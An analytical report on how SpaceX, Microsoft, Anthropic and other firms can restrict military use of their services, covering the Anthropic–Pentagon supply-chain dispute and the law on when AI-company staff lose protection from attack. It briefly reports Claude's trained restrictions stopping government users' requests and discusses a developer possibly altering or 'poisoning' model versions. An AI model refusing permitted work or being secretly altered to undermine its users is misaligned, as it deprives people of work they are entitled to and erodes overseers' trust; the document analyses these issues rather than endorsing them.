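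Microsoft's decision in September 2025 stemmed from an investigation published in August by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, the latter two Israeli outlets. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, partly in data centres in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used the archive to research targets for air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft's internal review in May had found no such use.

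Microsoft hired an outside law firm to conduct another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry, citing its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

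Smith said that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented investigators from reading the customer's files. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Those records also existed in May, but by August reporters had told Microsoft which customer to look at and what to look for. Although some employees had protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, the review that led to the withdrawal came only after the Guardian's report.

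The withdrawal seems to have had little military effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the archive out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, apparently planning to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli security official told reporters that the army's capabilities had not been damaged. The official had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the unit had seven weeks' notice and a rival supplier. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including its cybersecurity work.

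### Defending Ukraine's networks, and a warning from Russia

In cyber defence, companies affected the war in Ukraine mostly by keeping systems running. On the morning of the invasion, 24 February 2022, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat that served Ukraine's military as well as households across Europe. According to Viasat, they got in through a badly configured remote-access system and sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. The attack also cut a German manufacturer's remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia, which denies carrying out offensive cyberattacks.

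Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first described a huge loss of communications but later explained that the army had relied mainly on land lines, with satellite as a backup. The second account is more detailed and suggests the attack was less decisive than its reputation. The attack still left a gap, which Starlink filled within days.

A few hours before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft's analysts spotted new software designed to wipe Ukrainian computers. Within three hours, the company had written a way to detect it. Microsoft added this to its antivirus product and warned the Ukrainian government. A White House official then asked the company to pass the details to other European countries. Microsoft learned of the operation before most governments did because its software was running on the machines under attack.

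Microsoft and Amazon also helped Ukraine move government data abroad. Ukrainian law had required much of this data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the rules a week before the invasion. Amazon sent in rugged storage devices to carry copies out to its cloud. The move proved timely when a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war. Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador to Britain, later told Reuters that "the whole state was preserved" and credited Starlink, which officials used to reach their data.

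Most of this work required only Ukraine's consent, since a company may protect its customer's computers. When Microsoft wanted to do more, it went to a US court, which in April 2022 let it take over seven internet domains that a Russian military intelligence group was using against Ukrainian and other targets. Microsoft donated some of the help, valuing that part at more than $400 million by the end of 2022, but Ukraine had no guarantee that the help would continue. It is uncertain how much the help changed the fighting, because failed cyberattacks leave few visible traces and much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell cyber defence.

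Russia saw this kind of commercial support as part of the war. In a September 2022 statement to the United Nations that did not name Starlink, it complained about the military use of civilian and commercial space infrastructure and warned that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". Russia's warning does not affect whether such an attack would be lawful, which depends on the test for military objectives. It is unclear whether Russia has tried to attack any Starlink facility, though Musk says it has repeatedly tried to jam the signal. After the whitelist took effect in 2026, the Russian television host Vladimir Solovyov suggested striking the satellites or the factories that make the terminals.

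### What gave each company its leverage

The table covers the cases in which someone restricted a service. The last three columns show what determined how much each restriction mattered.

| Case | Who decided | Live control | Sight of the use | Substitute for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Musk, citing escalation and later sanctions | Yes | Ukraine told him | None ready |
| Kherson, 2022 | Musk, by Reuters' account | Yes | Partial | None ready |
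| Satellite images, 2025 | US government | Over new images only | Not needed | Some |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Microsoft, after press exposure | Yes | Business records only | Another cloud |
| Russian terminals, 2026 | SpaceX with Ukraine | Yes | Speed data and Ukraine's list | Slower networks |
| Ukrainian terminals, 2026 | Probably the White House | Yes | Speed data | None ready |

The availability of a substitute explains more than live control does about why some decisions hurt and others did not, since nearly all the companies had live control. Microsoft could disable an account as easily as SpaceX could switch off coverage in an area, but the Israeli unit could move its data elsewhere, while soldiers near Kherson had no other network. Time matters for the same reason. An army that loses its connection during an assault may lose the assault, whereas one that has weeks to move can treat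 a cut-off as an expense.

Whether a company acts, and how precisely, depends partly on how much it can see of the way its product is used. Microsoft did nothing about the archive of phone calls until journalists described it. SpaceX could measure a terminal's speed but needed Ukraine to say whose terminal it was, so its February limits also cut off some Ukrainians. Even a company that helps willingly may know very little, as in Horowitz's example of a cyber intelligence firm that warns an army without knowing who the threat is or what the army will do in response. An AI developer whose model runs where it can neither monitor it nor switch it off, as Anthropic's did at the Pentagon, is less able to respond than any of these firms.

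The companies had the most discretion when they were donating a service or had no government contract. In 2022 Musk could refuse Ukraine's request without breaking any known promise to Washington. Once the US government was paying for the service and controlled Starshield, it could apparently order the limits itself. Public funding therefore reduced Musk's power over the front line, as the senators had wanted in 2023, but it did not make Ukraine's connection more secure, because the US government had its own dispute with Kyiv.

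Governments that depend on these services have tried to avoid relying on a single company. Taiwan is building its own satellite network, partly because of Musk's business interests in China, and Ukraine has looked for European alternatives to Starlink. Poland, which had paid for about half of Ukraine's terminals by 2025, uses several providers itself. "In wartime, you want redundancy," its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said in April 2025. But redundancy is expensive, and in October 2026 Ukraine still had no replacement for Starlink ready.

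## Who can limit or stop a military's use of an AI model

An AI developer has five possible ways to limit a military's use of its model: train it to refuse some requests, run filters alongside it, write limits into the contract, change the model through updates, or withdraw the service. Most of these weaken or disappear once the model runs on a classified network that the developer cannot reach. SpaceX, by contrast, could cut off a terminal in the middle of a battle because the signal passed through its own satellites. The best evidence on AI developers' control comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, in which both sides had to describe in written declarations what the company could do.

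### Five means of control

A developer can also limit military use through training, which stays with the model wherever it is deployed. Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution" of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, according to the appeals court's ruling in one of the two cases, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). A model trained this way can refuse a request on a sealed network without anybody at Anthropic knowing. But the developer has to choose in advance what the model should refuse, and the model can assess a request only from the text it receives. A request to rank ten buildings may look the same whether a person or a weapon will act on the answer. Training is also unreliable, since models sometimes behave in ways their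 developers did not intend.

Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers while the model runs. In Anthropic's commercial service, they can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, had only a risk-scoring tool that Anthropic could not read or use to block anything. How much control a filter gives the developer depends on who operates it. The developer can see what customers are doing and intervene when the filter runs on its own servers, but may be unable to do either when it runs on the Pentagon's machines.

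Anthropic's contract terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" and that Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing it technologically". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have had to hear about a breach from a journalist, a partner or the Pentagon itself. It could then have complained, sued or ended the contract, but none of these would have been quick enough to stop an air strike.

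The fourth means is updates, which give the developer more influence over the next version than over the current one. Anthropic decides what goes into a new Claude model and whether to offer it, and the Pentagon tests the model before deciding whether to install it. An army that distrusts the new version can keep the old one, but it will soon fall behind what other armies and companies are using.

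Withdrawal is the bluntest of the five. A company that serves a model from its own cloud can stop at once, much as SpaceX can. But if Anthropic had withdrawn, the Pentagon could have kept using the copy of Claude it already had until someone removed it. A government can also resist a withdrawal. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, he warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

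### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic got on well until late 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy contained the two prohibitions throughout. The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two prohibitions.

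The first covered lethal autonomous warfare, which the appeals court describes as a deployment in which Claude "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", decides that the conditions for an attack exist, and launches the strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this reliably. The second covered mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

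On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order came under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, continued to exchange drafts in private. Meanwhile, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

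In a smaller episode that added to the distrust, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the appeals court's record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Nobody has shown what the executive was worried about. Anthropic took no step to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to this use.

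Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from covered defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

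Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch, so Claude was still on its systems when the war with Iran began the following day.

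The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth made the formal findings under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

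The early rulings differed. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

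### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so on its face it required OpenAI and any later supplier to accept "any lawful use" unless the department made an exception. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors that "have never raised" such concerns.

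OpenAI says it also has red lines, which it protects by serving the model from the cloud and keeping full discretion over the safety software. Amodei called this software "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the software works.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a modest role for the company in a meeting with employees that week. He said they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (Techdirt quotes a partial transcript that CNBC had reviewed). Some staff evidently disagreed, as employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

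If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon broke with a supplier that had written limits but no way to enforce them on the network, and signed with one that can intervene while officers are using its model. The OpenAI arrangement could still leave the Pentagon with more contractual authority. If OpenAI's filter blocked a lawful request, the department could argue that the company had broken its promise to allow any lawful use, and OpenAI could answer that the contract gave it discretion over the filter. The outcome would depend on how the two clauses fit together. Either way, an officer in the middle of an operation would have to deal with the refusal before the contract dispute was resolved.

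The same question applies to xAI, whose Grok model Pentagon staff also use. An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's right to object to a lawful operation, but not the refusals trained into the model. It also does not stop a supplier from cutting off a service it runs, although the supplier might then have to pay damages. The clause helps the Pentagon most when it holds the model on its own machines, where Anthropic had the least power to interfere.

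### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against it on 25 September. Both reviewed findings that Hegseth made about the same product on the same day, but under statutes that define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
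| Possible effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Court and result | Northern District of California, for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, for the Pentagon |

Congress passed the first provision in 2010, when it was worried about attacks through foreign-made components, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that the provision's text is "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Unlike a saboteur, Anthropic had told the Pentagon what it would not allow and had offered to help move the work to another vendor.

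In her order, Lin also rejected the government's factual case. Michael had said in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and described only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every new model before use, controls when to install it, and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss tampering. She also noted that the government had kept discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, with the company while calling it a threat, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model.

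Lin also found that Hegseth had relied on Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, for the risk assessment that the regulations require from the department's intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that the government was punishing the company for its speech. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

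Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied a broader law, Section 4713, which does not mention adversaries and whose last verb is "manipulate". In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains restrictions into it, and those restrictions may "deny" the Pentagon a function it wants. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's explanation that the company's motives were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

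Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but the majority's reasoning did not depend on one. Katsas wrote that each new version arrives with Anthropic's choices trained into it, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The sharpest factual difference between the two rulings is that Lin considered a fixed model that the Pentagon had tested and could keep, while Katsas considered a supply of models over several years. Lin's description is more accurate for a short campaign, but a department that wants up-to-date AI will have to keep going back to the developer.

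The appeals court also gave more weight to earlier problems. It noted that Anthropic's restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the question about the overseas operation had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Lin knew of both problems but gave them little weight. The refusals she discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. The incidents show that a model can refuse a government user, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would deliberately make it do so.

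On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not over its views on regulation. On procedure, the court found that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance was harmless, because the company received the supporting documents on 19 March, replied, and had its request for reconsideration denied on 3 June. The court also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each contractor.

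Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires a deliberate act of subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not aim the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

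The text gives each reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it put "maliciously" next to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others can apply without malice. But if training a model to refuse something counts as manipulating it, practically every AI developer meets the definition, and almost the only limit left on the power is the secretary's own judgement that an exclusion is necessary. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty this creates for contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

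Both rulings are in force. Lin set aside the first designation and the wider bans, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from choosing another supplier. The second designation still excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The statute covers the department's own contracts and the subcontracts under them, so this designation is narrower than Hegseth's original post, which would have cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Even when defending the designation that Lin struck down, the Justice Department said that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

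On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition still appeared to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, but it shows that the full court is willing to step in.

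### The argument over a supplier's veto

The case against a developer's veto is that decisions about war should be made by people the public can hold to account. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Trump put this crudely when he wrote that the decision "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, objects more practically in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". He had filed a brief for the government.

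The Kherson shutdown, as Reuters described it, is a good reason to take a supplier's power over military operations seriously. Soldiers lost their connections during an offensive because a businessman had made his own judgement about nuclear escalation. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its limits in writing, and they had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, so officials could plan around them as they plan around a missile's range.

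One part of Anthropic's position did come close to a veto. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call Anthropic "in real time" to get an exception to one of the red lines. Lin saw this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and she may well be right legally. For the Pentagon, it meant that an official might have to call the company for permission during an emergency. A fixed rule would have been stricter, but it would have left less to the company's judgement at the time.

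The opposing argument is that a manufacturer may say what its product cannot do safely. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail and were "not second-guessing" its operational expertise. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and was in a good position to judge its reliability. Officials who ignore such a warning would also find it harder to defend the result. What a developer knew and could control also matters if victims later sue it. However, two of the three appeals judges saw AI's unpredictability as a reason for concern about the product itself. Rao called it "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

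The safety argument is weaker for mass surveillance. Anthropic's main objection was that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and a more reliable Claude would make that problem worse. Anthropic also raised a concern about performance, that Claude might gather more than its user intended. Whether to allow such surveillance is a political question that Congress ought to answer. Until it does, a company can reasonably decline to take part, though more as a matter of conscience than of technical knowledge.

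Defenders of Anthropic add that the buyer can switch to another supplier. The Pentagon did, and by October a Palantir executive was saying that the change had had no operational impact. Switching was complicated, though, because much of the Pentagon's access to Claude came through contractors. The government told Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers were not adequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She answered that existing rules already seemed to cover the problem and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it. The department had an easier option than declaring an American company a security risk, but it did need some way to remove a subcontractor's product from its systems.

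The Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere also depends on other suppliers allowing the uses that one company prohibits. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If all of them had kept the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon could not have bought a leading model for those uses, and a few executives would in effect have set national policy. But if the designation can cost a company billions of dollars for refusing a clause, its rivals will accept the clause whatever they think of their models' reliability, and the Pentagon will hear fewer warnings from the people who know the models best.

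Officials are in principle more accountable than executives, but this assumes that they answer for what they decide. The Pentagon's report on the school in Minab shows how slow that can be. A sounder distinction is between limits that a supplier announces before the sale and powers that it can use at its discretion once the fighting has started. Officials can weigh an announced limit, accept it or buy something else, and then answer for the choice, but they cannot do this with a decision that an executive makes on the night of an attack. By this standard, Anthropic's two prohibitions are acceptable and its telephone exception is doubtful. OpenAI's full discretion over its safety software needs more scrutiny than it has had.

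Under the majority's reading of the 2018 statute, a supplier that openly tells the Pentagon what its model will refuse fits the definition of a supply chain risk just as well as one that hides it. That will remain so unless the full court rejects this reading or Congress amends the statute.

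## When an AI company's employees lose protection from attack

An employee who changes what a model does during a military campaign gives the company influence over the war, and can also become a lawful target, because civilians lose protection through what they personally do. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, removes protection only while a civilian takes "a direct part in hostilities". Working for a company on an enemy's list of targets is therefore not enough to make someone a lawful target. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, but the Red Cross regards the rule as customary law, which binds every state. The Pentagon supports the principle but objects to the wording.

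No treaty defines taking a "direct part" in hostilities. Lawyers usually start from the definition proposed in the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009). The guidance followed five meetings, each with 40 to 50 academic, military and government experts, who disagreed on several points. The definition is the ICRC's own view and does not bind states.

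### Three criteria

For Melzer, an act is direct participation only if it meets three criteria. The first, the threshold of harm, requires that the act be likely either to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. Military harm need not be large or violent. Wiretapping an enemy headquarters, interfering with a military computer network and passing on targeting data all count. A civilian who merely refuses to help an army does not harm it in this sense, so an employee who turns down a military request stays protected.

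This criterion excludes very little digital work. Greipl and colleagues (2025) report experts' concern that almost any cyber activity might "adversely affect" an enemy's military. The same is true of AI, since any software that helps an army fight better puts its enemy at a disadvantage.

Direct causation excludes much more, because the harm must follow in "one causal step". This rules out work that only builds up an army's capacity, such as designing weapons, making them or supplying electricity. The rule applies even if the army could not fight without the work, so cooks and ammunition factory workers keep their protection.

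Melzer treats an act as a direct cause of harm if it causes the harm in one step, or if it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated military operation and that operation does the harm directly. The first test, read literally, would cover hardly anyone in a modern air strike except the person who releases the weapon. In a drone attack, the second test also covers the people who fly the aircraft by remote control, mark the target, collect the data and relay the orders, even though few of them could cause the harm alone. Most hard cases involving AI staff depend on whether their work is an integral part of such an operation.

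The last criterion, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one side by harming the other. The test depends on the act's purpose as an observer could see it, so an engineer who privately opposes the war but helps to plan a strike still meets it. Stealing army equipment to sell it fails the test, even if the theft does the army serious harm. Melzer makes an exception for people who are completely unaware of the part they are playing, such as a driver who does not know there is a bomb in the van.

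If there is doubt about any of the three criteria, the usual presumption is that the civilian remains protected from attack. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its manual in 2023.

### How long the loss of protection lasts

Under Melzer's reading, civilians lose protection while they carry out a hostile act, prepare for that specific act, or travel to and from it. Someone who works at a keyboard does not need to travel, so the period without protection can be short. An engineer who helps with a strike from nine until noon could be a lawful target during those hours and regain protection afterwards.

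Civilians regain protection from attack each time they stop participating directly in hostilities, which critics call a "revolving door". Melzer accepts the term but defends the result, arguing that a civilian who has stopped poses no military threat at that moment and that soldiers cannot reliably predict whether the person will start again.

The Pentagon's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) rejects the "revolving door", the idea that civilians regain protection each time they pause between hostile acts. Under the manual, a civilian who took part in hostilities once and has permanently stopped is protected again, but one who takes part repeatedly can also be attacked in the intervals. American military lawyers reason that otherwise the "farmer by day, guerilla by night" would be safer than a soldier, whom the enemy may attack while he is asleep or queuing for a meal. On this view, an engineer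 who worked on military strikes every morning would be a lawful target at home in the evening.

Melzer also holds that contractors stop being civilians if a state in effect makes them part of its armed forces by giving them a continuous combat function. Most of the experts he consulted thought this happens whenever a state authorises contractors to take a direct part in hostilities on its behalf, even if they never formally enlist. An engineer whose regular job is preparing strikes could therefore be a lawful target at any hour under either approach, so the disagreement matters more for people who help only occasionally.

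Software also makes it harder to say when an act ends. If a civilian sets a cyber operation to run next week, there is general agreement that the civilian may lose protection when starting the operation. Greipl and colleagues report that many experts would restore protection once the civilian no longer controls when the operation runs or what it does. By the same reasoning, an engineer who supervises an AI agent through a long operation would be without protection for longer than one who starts the agent and cannot call it back.

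### What the critics would count

Michael Schmitt (2010), an American law professor who wrote a paper for the ICRC's expert meetings, objects to the threshold of harm because it ignores acts that help one side without visibly hurting the other. His example is a civilian who repairs a damaged runway at a forward airfield. The repair strengthens one army much more obviously than it weakens the other, but he thinks it should count. He would use causation to keep the category from growing too wide, asking how closely the act is tied to the benefit.

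Including benefit would matter a great deal for AI companies, because most of their work for armies resembles the runway repair. Nearly everything they do for a military customer would then meet the first criterion, and their staff's protection would depend mainly on the causation criterion.

Schmitt has also proposed a looser test of causation. Völkerrechtsblog quotes him as asking about "the criticality of the act to the direct application of violence against the enemy". He has applied it to the Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel targeted in June 2025, arguing that they might lose protection because some weapons matter far more than others. Most scholars think the scientists kept their protection unless they were working on a specific military operation. Melzer objects that an attacker can easily persuade itself that any talented enemy specialist is critical.

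In a separate article, Schmitt wrote that the ICRC's interpretations "skew the balance towards humanity" and predicted that states would treat them sceptically. At least one state, the United States, did. Its Department of Defense declined to accept significant parts of the interpretations as customary law, and the department's manual lists considerations for commanders to weigh, including how much harm the act causes, how close it is to the fighting, how important it is to the war effort and whether soldiers traditionally do such work. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts this approach with the ICRC's.

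A list of considerations is more flexible than three compulsory criteria, but employees will find it harder to tell which work would end their protection. The manual protects people who work in a munitions factory far from the fighting. But a footnote quotes a 1989 memorandum by the Army lawyer W. Hays Parks, who suggested that civilians may be lawful targets if they contribute more to the war in their civilian jobs than they would in uniform. His main example was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb and employed more than 900 civilians.

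Parks's rule of thumb would expose most AI researchers to attack, because they would contribute more to a war through their research than as infantry. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the protection of munitions workers, and it comes from a footnote, which is weak authority for killing anyone. But an enemy could cite it, and the United States has more to lose from a broad test than most countries because so many of the leading AI companies are there.

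### Five employees

An engineer who trains a general-purpose model has the clearest claim to protection. The engineer's work does not meet the requirement of direct causation, because it resembles scientific research or weapons design, which Melzer treats as indirect even when an army depends on it. The work also lacks a belligerent nexus, since the engineer is building a product for customers of every kind and has not designed it to harm a particular enemy. During the expert meetings, some participants doubted whether the law could protect a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war, and cited the nuclear experts of the Second World War. That doubt would be hard to extend to an engineer whose model is used mostly to write emails and computer code.

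An engineer who tunes a model to recognise one enemy's vehicles is harder to classify. The purpose is plainly hostile, and better recognition is likely to lead to the loss of enemy tanks, so the classification depends on whether the engineer's work causes that harm directly. Melzer distinguishes between preparing a specific hostile act and building a general capacity to carry out unspecified ones. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack is direct participation, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew picks the target in flight, but moving bombs from a factory to a storehouse for later use is not.

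Tuning a model for unspecified future battles is closer to stocking a weapons storehouse. If the air force wants the model to find a particular brigade's missile launchers before tomorrow's raid, the engineer who tunes it is closer to the person loading weapons onto the aircraft. Melzer makes the same distinction for people who train soldiers. Their work is normally indirect participation in hostilities, but it becomes direct if they train soldiers for a predetermined attack.

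Experts would disagree about the cases in between. Those at the ICRC's meetings could not agree whether building improvised bombs for an armed group was general production or preparation for an attack. Schmitt would more readily accept that the tuning meets the threshold of harm, because it benefits one side, but he would still require a close causal link. The Pentagon's manual is the least favourable to the engineer, since it extends direct participation to acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. The engineer's best answer would be to compare the work with a munitions worker's, which can contribute just as much.

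A company engineer at a military headquarters who runs queries for a planned strike is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. The queries are an integral part of a specific attack, which meets the causation requirement, and Melzer's examples of direct participation include identifying targets and analysing tactical intelligence for attacking forces. The Department of Defense also lists planning a combat operation, and relaying information for immediate use in one, as direct participation.

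Melzer treats distance as a clue at most, so the engineer's legal position would be much the same if they ran the queries from home in California instead of at the headquarters. A colleague at the next desk who uses the same model to order spare parts for the canteen would keep legal protection from attack, but a bomb aimed at the headquarters would still hit both of them.

The next employee changes a model's limits during a campaign at the military's request. According to OpenAI's account of its Pentagon contract, its staff could do this. Melzer, writing in 2009, did not consider such a case, but his distinction between specific and general preparation can be applied to it. Suppose planners are preparing to bomb a bridge that night and the model refuses to compare the available weapons. An employee who lifts the refusal so the planners can finish has probably taken part in that attack. An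 employee who lifts it for every military user for the rest of the war has increased the army's general capacity, which is indirect participation.

Causation therefore decides this case too. An employee could change the same setting for a single mission or in a general release, and would keep protection only in the second case, even though that change has the wider effect. The law has always worked this way. Workers in a shell factory keep their protection, although the factory contributes more to a war than any single gunner does. But a factory worker is rarely asked to make a shell for a particular gun to fire that evening, while a software engineer might well be asked to make a change for a particular mission. A company that wants to protect its staff could refuse such requests and release changes only on a general schedule.

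An employee who tightens the limits on a system that soldiers are using, or disables it, as SpaceX staff reportedly did near Kherson, may harm one side's operations directly enough to meet the first two criteria. Whether the employee loses protection would then depend on belligerent nexus. An employee who cuts the service to help the other side is taking part in the war, but one who does so to keep the company out of it, or to enforce the company's terms, probably is not. The soldiers who lose their connection may find it hard to tell which motive the employee had.

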